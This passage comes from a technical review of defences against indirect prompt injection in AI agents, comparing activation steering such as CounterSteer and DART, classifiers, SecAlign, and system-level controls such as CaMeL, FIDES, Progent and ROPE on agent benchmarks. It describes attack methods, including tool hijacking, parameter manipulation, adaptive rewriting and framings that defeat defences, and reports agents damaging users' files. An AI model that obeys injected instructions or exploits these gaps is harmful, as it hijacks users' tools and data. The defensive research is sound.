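Step 4 eliminated candidates that had looked good until then. One of these directions separated new attacks cleanly, but steering along it left attack success at about 30%. Russinovich concludes that this direction encoded the decision's outcome, not its cause. Adding the accepted direction raised Llama 3.1 8B's obedience from 13.5% to 55.8%, and GLM-4.5-Air's from 62% to 83%. Gemma-4-31B already obeyed every order in this test, so adding the direction could not raise its obedience.

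The procedure still involves a lot of searching. For gpt-oss-20b, the search covered at least 16 directions, 16 strengths and 20 combinations or variants. One variant beat the eventual choice in every comparison during development, but Russinovich rejected it. Only the separate final test showed that it was worse, with parameter manipulation through web pages succeeding in 16.7% of cases, against 4.2% for the eventual choice.

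### The edit to every tool-output token

While the model reads its input, the software replaces the activation *h* of each tool-output token with

*h*′ = ‖*h*‖ · ( *h* − *ασd* ) / ‖*h* − *ασd*‖,

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. The number *σ* is the standard deviation of the fitting activations along *d*, and *α* sets the strength. The formula subtracts a fixed amount along the direction and then restores the original length.

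Suppose *h* is (3, 4), *d* points along the first axis and *ασ* is 2. Subtracting 2 from the first component gives (1, 4), which has length √17, or about 4.12. Rescaling to the original length of 5 gives about (1.21, 4.85). The component along *d* has shrunk from 3 to about 1.21, and the vector has turned by about 23 degrees.

In gpt-oss-20b, CounterSteer makes this edit at layers 12, 16 and 20. It doesn't edit anything the model writes, but the model's answer draws on the edited activations through attention. It doesn't edit the user's request either, so text that a user copies into it from a web page gets no protection. CounterSteer needs only access to the activations and a record of where each tool output begins and ends, and it added no measurable delay. ASIDE also rotates the vectors of data tokens, but it does so at the embedding, and the model needs fine-tuning to work with the result.

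The same subtraction turns a longer vector less. If *h* were (6, 8), it would turn by only about 10 degrees, so text that produced longer activations could weaken the defence. On gpt-oss-20b, a 25% increase in length would have raised the success rate of parameter manipulation from 9.6% to 59.6%. However, none of the 14 kinds of text that Russinovich tried lengthened the activations of the injected order by even 1%.

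### Results on five models

Russinovich tested CounterSteer on 180 AgentDojo cases and on single exchanges, where web pages and tool logs contained attacks not used in fitting. The ranges below cover different types of attack, and the last column compares the defended model's utility without an attack to the undefended model's.

| Model | New attacks, no defence | New attacks, CounterSteer | AgentDojo attack success, no defence | AgentDojo attack success, CounterSteer | Utility kept |
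|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 59–98% | 0–13.5% | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52–100% | 0–17.3% | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87–96% | 0–3.8% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 81% | 1.9% | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 3.8% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

These are large reductions for a method that doesn't retrain the model. The Llama row deserves the least weight, because that model completed only about a quarter of the AgentDojo tasks even without a defence. The utility figure for gpt-oss-20b was calculated ignoring unusual spaces and dashes in its answers, and is 85.2% with the benchmark's original checker.

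On AgentDyn, the harder test of utility, attack success on gpt-oss-20b fell from 39.3% to 3.1%, and the model kept about 90% of its utility. The milder attention gates kept 94% of utility and let 8.9% of attacks through, while the stronger ones kept 72% and let 0.9% through. Both gpt-oss-20b results fall between these, though the two studies used different setups. GLM-4.5-Air kept only 78.8% of its utility on AgentDyn.

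Performance drops more when the model has to reason closely about the edited text. Russinovich presented standard exam questions to gpt-oss-20b as tool output. Its score on school mathematics stayed at 91.2%, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 81.0% to 70.2%. The MMLU loss occurred only when the correct answer was not the first option. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, the score fell from 67.2% to 52.0%. Part of the IFEval drop is intended, since the instructions were inside tool output.

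CounterSteer also changed summaries of web pages. A judging model rated only 38.5% of gpt-oss-20b's summaries with CounterSteer as equivalent to the undefended model's. But when the undefended model wrote its summaries again, only 46.2% counted as equivalent, so most of the difference was ordinary variation. Over four such tests, CounterSteer scored about 7 to 9 points below this baseline.

### Attackers who adapt to the edit

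AutoDojo also includes an attack that rewrites injected text in response to the defended agent's behaviour. CounterSteer reduced the attack's success rate after six rounds from 67.3% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, but only from 37.7% to 30.7% on Llama 3.1 8B.

Most of the successful attacks on gpt-oss-20b did not depend on the rewriting. The starting texts alone succeeded 14.7% of the time. The success rate was highest in the banking tasks, at 46%, because users there let a document determine a payment. False data in a bill can cause the wrong payment even if the bill contains no instructions.

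In another test, an attacker with the exact vector and the model's weights optimised the injected text to hijack tools, and succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. Russinovich also replayed 2,018 emails that had succeeded in the LLMail-Inject contest. They caused the forbidden tool call in 128 of 2,052 attempts on the undefended gpt-oss-20b and in none with CounterSteer. But the contestants wrote these emails to beat other models, so the replay doesn't test whether people could adapt to CounterSteer. The AutoDojo test also ran for only six rounds, and a serious attacker could run many more.

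### Rivals that wait for a signal or prune the text

CounterSteer makes its edit whether or not there is an attack. Its closest relatives act only when a probe raises an alarm. ICON, by Wang and colleagues, starts from the observation that successful injections concentrate the model's attention on a few tokens. For each token *i* that the model writes, it computes

*E*ᵢ = −( Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ log *a*ᵢⱼ ) / log *N*,

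where *a*ᵢⱼ is a head's attention weight from token *i* to earlier token *j* and *N* is the number of earlier tokens. A head's focus score is 1 minus the average *E*. With four earlier tokens and equal weights, *E* is 1 and the score is 0. If one token gets 97% of the attention and the others get 1% each, the score is about 0.88.

When a classifier trained on such values flags a likely attack, ICON weakens attention to the suspicious tokens and strengthens attention to those relevant to the task. Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.4% and a gain in task utility of over 50%, after a few minutes of training on several hundred examples. A legitimate task, such as copying a verification code from an email, might also concentrate attention, so the classifier has to distinguish such tasks from attacks.

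ARGUS, by Lu and colleagues, edits a model's activations when a probe detects injected text, then filters the result. Its own tests cover only models that also process images or other media. Russinovich tried to transfer ARGUS's rule for choosing how strongly to edit, but got no valid measurement.

Dong and colleagues propose AGRI in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), where their exposure probe is used to decide when to intervene in the model's reasoning. In Russinovich's version, after an alarm, the software starts the reasoning with prepared text and the model continues from there.

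CachePrune edits the stored key and value vectors of untrusted text, whether or not an attack has been detected. It removes parts that an earlier analysis linked to following instructions. Its developers reported that this reduced attack success from 27.9% to 7.4% on a question-answering test.

Russinovich compared several defences on gpt-oss-20b. PromptGuard-2, DeBERTa and PIGuard are classifiers that delete suspicious tool output. The reminder and the repeated request change the prompt. CounterSteer's figures differ slightly from those above because they come from a different run.

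| Defence | AgentDojo attack success | Utility kept, no attack | AutoDojo attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% | 67.3% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% | 17.5% |
| AGRI | 6.2% | 78.0% | 14.3% |
| CachePrune | 21.6% | 88.7% | 30.5% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 100% | 52.7% |
| DeBERTa | 3.4% | 47.2% | 14.6% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| Spotlighting with delimiters | 42.0% | 92.5% | 58.5% |
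| Reminder | 27.3% | 88.7% | 47.3% |
| Repeated request | 31.6% | 88.2% | 48.9% |
| SecAlign | not comparable | 90.4% | 16.0% |

DeBERTa and PIGuard stopped more attacks than CounterSteer but deleted more than half of the harmless tool outputs. PromptGuard-2 did no damage when there was no attack, but during attacks it deleted useful content along with the injected text. Utility then fell to 31.1%, compared with 55.1% for the undefended model and 71.6% with CounterSteer.

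AGRI was slightly more secure than CounterSteer here but reduced utility more. On Qwen3-30B, AGRI didn't reduce utility, but AutoDojo succeeded against it 41.1% of the time, more than twice its rate against CounterSteer. The model often carried out attacks that the probe had flagged. In a separate AgentDojo comparison, SecAlign performed about as well as CounterSteer, with 9 of 180 attacks succeeding against SecAlign and 12 against CounterSteer, but SecAlign requires fine-tuning.

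Russinovich developed CounterSteer and rebuilt CachePrune and AGRI for these tests, so the original developers of CachePrune and AGRI might have got better results from those two methods. The comparison leaves out ICON, DefensiveTokens, Meta SecAlign and the attention gates.

### Where the model decides to obey

CounterSteer works much better against some kinds of misuse than others. Russinovich explains this with a map of where the decision to obey arises.

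| Misuse | Where the decision arises | What stopped it in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tool hijack | In the tool output, as the model reads it | CounterSteer, in most cases |
| Parameter manipulation | In the model's reasoning, as it writes the value | Only fine-tuning with SecAlign |
| Delegated authority | In the user's request, which grants the authority | Nothing tested; it needs limits outside the model |

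The evidence for the middle row comes from a search over 24 ways of framing each injected request. At least one framing defeated CounterSteer in 3 of 18 tool hijacking cases and 13 of 18 parameter manipulation cases. CounterSteer still reduced the success rate of parameter manipulation attempts from 70.8% to 30.3%. The successful framings included mild ones that presented the attacker's value as a correction. The same search defeated SecAlign in only 1 of 18 cases, but SecAlign's training had included these types of framing.

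To find out why, Russinovich trained linear probes to predict whether the model would adopt the attacker's value. Probes on the activations of the injected text had an AUROC of 0.53, close to guessing, and probes on later parts of the prompt did no better. Probes at the point where the model wrote the value had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.90. The model typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and then adopted its value, about 1,300 characters into its output. In the inbox example, the assistant would first note that the email gives a new address for Ana and later fill in that address.

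Adding steering at the point where the model writes the value hardly helped. At the greatest strength that left the model able to work, 4 of 65 attacks succeeded, compared with 5 of 65 without the added steering. The framing search still beat the combined defence in 11 of 18 cases. Apparently the decision has already formed in the reasoning by the time a probe can read it.

The line on the map is probably too sharp. CounterSteer edits only tool output, yet on attacks not used in fitting, it reduced parameter manipulation from 80.8% to 1.9% on GLM-4.5-Air and from 96.2% to 3.8% on Gemma-4-31B. The tool output's activations must therefore contain something that influences the later decision, even if these linear probes couldn't find it. The influence seems to depend on how much authority the injected text claims. The edit reduced the injected text's success by 65% to 79% when the text claimed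 some authority, but by only 34% when it was a bare request.

By design, CounterSteer does not cover cases where the user has delegated authority, because obeying an instruction in tool output can then be correct. It subtracts the same vector whether the email is from Ana or the stranger. The pattern it targets is also weak or absent in these cases, so the edit has less to remove.

In 36 of the 180 AgentDojo cases, the user's request delegates authority to outside content. On gpt-oss-20b, all 14 attacks that still succeeded were among these cases. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 80.6% of the delegated cases and 39.0% of the others. The pattern was weaker on Qwen3-30B, where 5 of the 13 attacks that still succeeded involved no delegation.

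### When role and obedience come apart

If injections succeed because the model mistakes tool output for the user's words, a direction that distinguishes the two roles should also control whether the model obeys injected text. Russinovich tested this on two models. On gpt-oss-20b, the role direction overlapped substantially with the obedience direction, and steering along it changed attack success. CounterSteer's version for this model combines the two directions. On Qwen3-30B, steering along the obedience direction worked, but steering along the role direction at a comparable strength had no effect.

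The probe results were similar. At all 12 layers examined in gpt-oss-20b, injected orders that succeeded had higher Userness than those that failed, which agrees with Ye and colleagues. Yet in 96% of the samples, the injected text scored higher as tool output on the probe than the legitimate text beside it. On Qwen3-30B, Userness did not predict success.

This strengthens the evidence that role confusion causes gpt-oss-20b to obey injected text. Mogford's steering had shown no effect on that model, but it used the reasoning direction and harmful chat requests instead of tool calls. Role confusion can't fully explain obedience in every model, however. The results for the other three models give no clear evidence either way.

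### A reminder in place of a vector

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, compared steering with a written warning and chose the warning. Their system, DART, looks for harm that builds up over several steps, each of which may seem acceptable. It records the last token's activation *h* before any context arrives and again after each new piece, such as a request or a tool output. It then adds up the changes along a direction *u*:

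*A* = Σᵢ ( *h*ᵢ₊₁ − *h*ᵢ )·*u*.

If three steps contribute 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, their total of 1.2 exceeds a threshold of 1, so DART raises an alarm even though no single step would have triggered one.

The direction is the average change in attacked conversations minus the average change in harmless ones. Harmless steps also contribute along this direction, and over a long conversation their contributions can add up and hide an attack. On one model, the average harmless step contributed about −6, so ten would add about −60. The researchers therefore remove from *u* the average harmless change and the main ways in which harmless changes vary. On ASEval, a benchmark of injected instructions, this raised the share of attacks detected from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the model.

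After an alarm, DART adds a reminder that quotes the step with the largest contribution and tells the model not to carry it out. Average attack success over six models fell from 97% to 52% on ASEval, and from 84% to 25% on MT-AgentRisk, where the user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. These tests count an attack as successful if the final response does not refuse, which is a cruder measure than checking what the tools did. DART detected every attack on MT-AgentRisk, so in the remaining 25% the model got the reminder and still didn't refuse.

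To see whether steering would do better, the researchers took 111 runs in which one of three Qwen3 models had carried out an injected order, and had the model redo the decision. An intervention counted as a success only if the model dropped the attacker's action and continued with the user's task. One form of steering added eight trained vectors to the end of the input. Training these vectors made a refusal more likely and reduced the activation along *u*, or along a random direction instead of *u* in a control.

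| Model | Vectors trained with *u* from other applications | Vectors trained with *u* from the same application | Vectors trained with a random direction | One-line reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 24% | 5% | 52% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 47% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 7% | 13% | 20% |

On the two larger models, the random direction did at least as well as *u*, so the small effect there seems to come from adding any vector. The reminder was far more effective on two of the three models.

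The researchers also edited the activations directly while Qwen3-14B wrote its answer:

*z*′ = *z* − *α*( *z*·*u* − *μ* )*u*,

where *z* is the current activation and *μ* is the average value along *u* in clean text. If *z* is (3, 4), *u* is the first axis and *μ* is 1, then *α* = 1 gives (1, 4), which is exactly the clean average along *u*. Doubling *α* gives (−1, 4), as far below the average as the original was above it.

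This intervention worked better than the reminder, but only in a narrow range of layers and strengths. With *α* = 2 at the middle layer, it succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 52% for the reminder. Success averaged 43% across the middle layers and 5% elsewhere. With *α* at 1 or below, the success rate never exceeded 16%. Wang and colleagues prefer the reminder because it doesn't require finding the right layer and strength, and because it leaves a written record of what triggered the alarm.

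DART's reminder can make attacks more successful because it quotes the suspicious text, and small models sometimes follow the quotation. On Qwen3-8B, it raised the success rate of InjecAgent's data-theft attacks from 33% to 87%. Withholding the suspicious tool output kept attack success at 9% or less on every model tested, but usually left more tasks unfinished. A reminder also did poorly in the CounterSteer comparison, where AutoDojo still succeeded 47.3% of the time. That reminder was a fixed text, whereas DART's responds to an alarm and names the suspicious step.

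### Why steering worked in one study and not the other

DART and CounterSteer compute their directions from different comparisons. DART's direction separates conversations that contain an attack from those that don't. In a check on Qwen3-8B, a direction of this kind flagged 98% of harmless orders inserted in the same way as an attack, so it mainly detects that an order is present. CounterSteer compares examples that all contain an order but differ in whether the model follows it, which is closer to what a defence needs to change. CounterSteer also discards any direction that fails to change behaviour, while DART chooses its direction for detection.

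CounterSteer also acts earlier, editing the tool output as the model reads it, before the order can influence the reasoning. Both forms of steering in the DART study came after the model had read the order, in runs where it had already obeyed once. Steering at that stage still had a 68% success rate at the middle layer, but the result depended heavily on the layer and the strength. Li and Li's mixed results came from steering at a similarly late point.

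The two studies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Random directions matched *u* in the test with added vectors, and direct editing at the right layer worked better than the reminder. But neither study tried the other's direction in its own setup, so it isn't clear whether the comparison used to find the direction or the timing of the edit matters more.

CounterSteer's own test against random directions was also inconclusive. On one set of attacks, the fitted direction reduced attack success to 2.6%, compared with 19.1% for a random direction of the same size. But the test used only six random directions, their results varied widely, and the difference was not statistically significant. Random directions reduced utility on AgentDojo at least as much as the fitted one, which suggests that much of the loss comes from disturbing the activations, whatever the direction.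 The better evidence for the fitted direction is that adding it made four of the five models obey injected text more often, which no random direction did.

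## What can be enforced outside the model?

Changes to a model can make it less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, but none reliably prevents it. Other defences limit which tool calls the surrounding software will run, even if the model is fooled. When ordinary code makes that decision, an attacker can't change it with more persuasive wording. The hard parts are choosing the rules and giving the code the information it needs to apply them.

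### Only the permissions the task needs

Least privilege is an old security principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that only summarises emails doesn't need the send tool. In one simple version, a model reads the request before work starts and lists the tools the task needs, and the application removes the others. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and successful injections fell from 152 to 20. But removing tools doesn't help against parameter manipulation.

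*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also restricts tool parameters. A policy is a list of rules, each allowing or forbidding a tool under certain conditions. If the user wants the summary sent to Ana, a rule can allow the send tool only with Ana's address. Code checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them from the request and proposes changes as the assistant learns more. This is a weak point, because the model proposing the changes also reads tool outputs, including any injected text. Progent therefore compares the set of tool calls *A*(*P*) that the current policy allows with the set *A*(*P*′) that the proposed one would allow. The new policy takes effect automatically only if

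*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that it allows nothing new. A logic solver checks this, so injected text can't influence the answer. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval.

Suppose the user says to do whatever Ana asks in her email. The first policy allows only reading that email. If Ana asks for the minutes to be sent to a client, sending them requires expanding the policy. If the stranger's email fools the policy-writing model, the model will also request an expansion, this time to send the bank statement, and the approver has to tell the two requests apart.

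On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% while preserving utility. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, but the software approved all of them automatically in this test, which removed the formal protection against injected expansions. The 1.0% therefore mostly measures how well the policy-writing model resisted fixed attacks. When a human reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

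### Keeping the tools away from the model that reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes values between them by name, so the privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's output without reading it.

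1. The privileged model asks for the emails. The controller fetches them and stores them under the name EMAILS.
2. The privileged model, which receives only that name, asks for a summary of EMAILS.
3. The controller gives the emails to the quarantined model and stores its answer as SUMMARY.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show SUMMARY to the user.

The stranger's order reaches only the quarantined model, which can't forward a bank statement. At worst, the order spoils the summary. As an exception to the separation, Willison allowed the quarantined model to pass on a choice from a fixed list of categories, since a category name can't contain an order. Even so, he called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model could undo it.

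The pattern also leaves the tool's inputs open to manipulation. If the user wants the summary sent to Ana and her address is in one of the emails, the quarantined model has to extract it. The stranger's text may make it return the stranger's address instead. The privileged model then calls the right tool at the right time but sends the summary to the stranger. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding this flaw and proposing a fix.

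### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, presents CaMeL, a system that keeps both models and also records where every value came from. In the example with Ana's address, it works like this.

1. From the user's request alone, the privileged model writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python:

```
emails  = read_inbox("today")
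summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", emails)
address = quarantined_model("Find Ana's address", emails)
send_email(address, summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, executes the plan line by line and calls the tools. The privileged model doesn't receive the results.
3. The quarantined model returns each value in the form the plan specifies, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe two kinds, one for the value's sources and one for who may read it. Here, both the summary and the address carry a label showing that they come from the emails.
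5. Before each tool call, a policy written in advance checks the tool, the parameters and their labels. If the policy for the send tool requires a trusted recipient, this address fails, and the application can block the call or ask the user.

If the user had typed Ana's address into the request, the same policy could allow the call. The stranger could then affect only the text of the summary.

CaMeL's strongest guarantee comes from its fixed plan. Untrusted text cannot change which calls the plan contains, their order or the conditions for making them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this control flow integrity. It holds however badly the quarantined model is fooled, provided that the user's request and the tools are trustworthy.

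The protection for values depends on correct labels and suitable policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value that passes a test for being trusted. Nothing guarantees that a model's summary is accurate.

Labels can also miss information that leaks through a plan's control flow. Suppose a plan emails a client "yes" if the user's private notes mention a merger and "no" otherwise. Neither word comes from the notes, so labels that follow only the data would let both through, yet the client learns whether the notes mention a merger. In a machine-checked analysis, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) concludes that labels that follow data but not control flow are insufficient for some plans. Refused calls can leak information too. In one example, an attacker who could see a refused call's parameters could learn about private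 notes, but seeing only the tool's name was harmless.

### What a fixed plan costs

*SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing system, reran CaMeL's released code on the 629 attacks and 97 harmless tasks of the original AgentDojo. No attack succeeded. CaMeL completed 31.0% of the tasks under attack and 29 of the harmless tasks (29.9%), while Progent completed 59 of the harmless tasks. CaMeL had previously shown high utility on AgentDojo, and the rerun needed an adapter to connect it to the benchmark, so some of the loss may come from the setup. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also found a substantial loss of utility when individual agents in a team used CaMeL.

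The hardest tasks for this design are those whose plan depends on what the assistant reads. If the user says to do whatever Ana asks, the privileged model can't write the program without reading her email. CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn because it would have had to revise its plan along the way.

A planner can prepare for some surprises by writing branches into the plan. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The plans had to allow for pop-ups, failed clicks and windows that might already be open. The average plan had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still couldn't add a step to the plan, but misleading content on the screen could make the assistant follow a branch meant for a different situation.

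CaMeL also checks each call only when the plan reaches it, so a plan that breaks a rule in its last step may already have carried out many earlier steps. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before any tool runs. One of their rules forbids any path through the plan in which a payment's recipient or amount comes from untrusted text. If a path breaks the rule, the software reports it to the model, which can try a different plan. To keep the check manageable, the software considers more paths through a loop than can occur, so it may reject some safe plans.

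### Labels without a fixed plan

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model choose its tool calls one at a time. Every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing who may read it. Data made from two sources is untrusted if either source is, and its permitted readers are those the sources have in common:

*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂.

Suppose the assistant combines a trusted calendar entry that the user, Ana, and Ben may read with an untrusted email that only the user and Ben may read. The result is untrusted, and Ana may not read it.

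Two basic policies use these labels. Under the integrity policy, an action with serious consequences, such as a payment, may run only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. A stricter form also requires the action's parameters to be trusted. Under the confidentiality policy, data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. An application can waive this policy when the decision to send the data came from a trusted context, on the assumption that the user intended to share it.

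The integrity policy would make an ordinary assistant nearly useless, since reading one stranger's email makes everything it decides afterwards untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted values in named variables, as in the two-model pattern. The model can pass these values to a tool or a quarantined model without reading them. It can also read a value, but its context then becomes untrusted.

A compromise is to restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no to a question such as "Does anyone ask for a meeting?", and a policy may allow the assistant to act on that answer. A yes-or-no answer can't contain an order to forward a bank statement, although an attacker could still make it wrong.

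With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, enforcing these policies reduced successful injections from 152 to zero, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The policies did this even without FIDES's stored values, but with a much greater loss of utility. The table shows utility without attacks.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
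| Ordinary assistant with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of the utility lost to the policies, except in travel, where GPT-4o often used the stored values incorrectly. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, raised utility in travel to 68%. FIDES with GPT-4o still scores 16 to 46 points lower than the unprotected assistant. The losses are largest in banking and Slack, where over 40% of the tasks require the assistant to read something before it can settle on a plan. With the policies switched off, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES because nothing stopped the model from opening an untrusted value and acting on it.

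The zero also depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. Developers don't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so they would have to mark more data as untrusted, which would reduce utility further, or risk missing a field.

### Whose value is it?

Under fixed labels, an email has the same status whether or not the user has told the assistant to follow it. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, let the request determine which sources count. Before the assistant starts, a language model called the router reads the request, some facts about the user's account and a table of sensitive parameters, such as the recipient of a payment. It then chooses a rule for each parameter. The main rules accept a value only if it appears in one of these places:

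- the user's request or verified identity
- content from a source the user named, if the platform has authenticated that source
- the user's own protected records, such as past orders

Software records the origin of each piece of tool output from the platform's metadata, not from claims made in the text. Before any call that changes something or sends data out, code checks, without using a language model, that every value restricted to accepted sources appears whole in text from one of them. For example, an accepted email that contains joanna@example.org doesn't make anna@example.org acceptable.

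ROPE handles much of the delegated-authority example. If the user says to do whatever Ana asks, ROPE can accept the client's address because it appears in an email that the platform attributes to Ana. It refuses the stranger's address, even if the stranger's email claims to come from Ana. But ROPE accepts or rejects each email as a whole, so if Ana quoted a stranger's address in her own email, ROPE would treat the address as coming from her.

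Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker can write never reaches a parameter protected by one of these rules. The proof assumes that the platform's metadata is accurate, that the protected records stay clean and that the table lists every sensitive parameter. Rewording an injection can't change the decision about a given value. The proof doesn't cover cases where the assistant chooses the wrong accepted value, or parameters it has to write freely, such as the body of an email.

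On AgentDyn with GPT-4o mini, ROPE reduced attack success from 49.6% to 0.3%. When there was no attack, the assistant completed 36.7% of the tasks with ROPE, compared with 46.7% with no defense, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. The rewriting attack from *AutoDojo* barely affected ROPE, but raised attack success against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% on the larger Qwen3-235B. ROPE shares developers with AgentDyn and AutoDojo, and AgentDyn's delegated tasks are the kind that ROPE was built for, so a comparison by an outside team would be more convincing.

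Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, 51 fixed attacks still succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of them, the harm was in the assistant's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In 21, the assistant put harmful content into a message to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link sent to a colleague. In the other 7, the user had let content that an attacker could write determine a sensitive value.

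The opposite error was more common. In 83 of 411 harmless runs, the task failed after ROPE refused a legitimate value because it appeared only in content that an attacker could have written. One user asked the assistant to pay an electricity bill, and ROPE refused the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. A check on origin cannot distinguish the electricity company's account number from one an attacker has substituted in the same document, so it has to refuse both or accept both.

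### Who writes the rules?

All these systems need someone to decide which tools are dangerous and which sources to trust. For ROPE, Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the table of sensitive parameters and default rules, and the researchers reviewed it. Any parameter missing from the table is unprotected. With Claude Opus 4.8 as ROPE's router, 0.3% of attacks succeeded on AgentDyn, compared with 5.8% with Gemini-3-Flash. Preventing the three cheaper routers tested from loosening any default rule reduced attack success to zero, but utility fell to between 15% and 18%.

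Leaving the rules to users may be worse. Willison had worked on application security for two decades and was still "deeply nervous" about designs that require users to think about security policies. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested user-written policies against actions that exceeded what the user had asked for. People who wrote their own policies blocked fewer of these actions than people with an ordinary approval system. Of the 148 that ran under self-written policies, users had approved 133 when prompted. The study covers overreach in general, not injection, but an application that asks users to approve suspicious tool calls relies on the same judgement.

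### Asking the user

Frequent questions make that judgement worse. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had approved a request that did not make clear how it would affect their files, such as one to run a script with a harmless-looking name. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that a long record of approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish the work rather than trust.

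Limits enforced outside the model can reduce how often the application asks for approval, because it needs to ask only about calls that break a rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counted the approvals that assistants would need to complete AgentDojo tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an assistant that asks before every consequential call needed an average of 48.2 approvals over a full run of the benchmark. Adding labels and policies reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8, with similar task completion.

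Prudentia tells the model what the policies are so that it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If Ana's email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of the tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 and completed 75.7%. But each endorsement has more serious consequences than a single approval, because a user who doesn't notice an instruction injected into an email endorses that instruction too. The Prudentia study doesn't measure this risk, because it assumes that users would notice and stop an attack.

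A sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage an agent can do, also reduces how often the agent needs the user's approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced approval requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. A sandbox is less useful for an email assistant because its job is to act on the outside world.

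*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the commercial agents it reviewed mostly lacked the strict, code-based enforcement that researchers propose. Often the only alternative to asking the user was to have a language model review each action. This avoids user fatigue, but if the reviewing model reads untrusted text, an attacker can try to fool it too.

### Gaps on both sides

Limits enforced outside the model are most useful against attacks that still work after changes to the model. CounterSteer only partly prevents parameter manipulation because the model can still adopt the attacker's value later in its reasoning. A rule that the recipient must appear in the user's request blocks the wrong address regardless of what the reasoning contains. Many such limits also work with commercial models whose weights and activations the developer can't access.

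Changes to the model are more useful where there is no wrong tool call to block, as with the hotel recommendation. They can also leave fewer bad calls for an imperfect policy to catch. When Shi and colleagues ran AgentDojo with Meta SecAlign, 4.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.3% with it.

A forged bill remains a problem for both kinds of defence. A model that treats the bill purely as data may still pay the wrong person, and ROPE avoids this only by refusing genuine bills too. Ma and colleagues suggest that platforms could supply verified signatures for content. If the electricity company signed its bills, the code could check that the account number came from the company before allowing the payment.

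## How far can these defences be trusted?

Most of the attack success rates above come from attacks that researchers chose before they tested the defence. A real attacker can study a defence and keep changing the text until the attack works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. They attacked each one with the known methods that seemed most likely to work, chosen from gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red-teaming. The human attacks came from an online contest with more than 500 participants. Two of the defences guard only against jailbreaks. The table shows how often automated attacks succeeded against the other ten.

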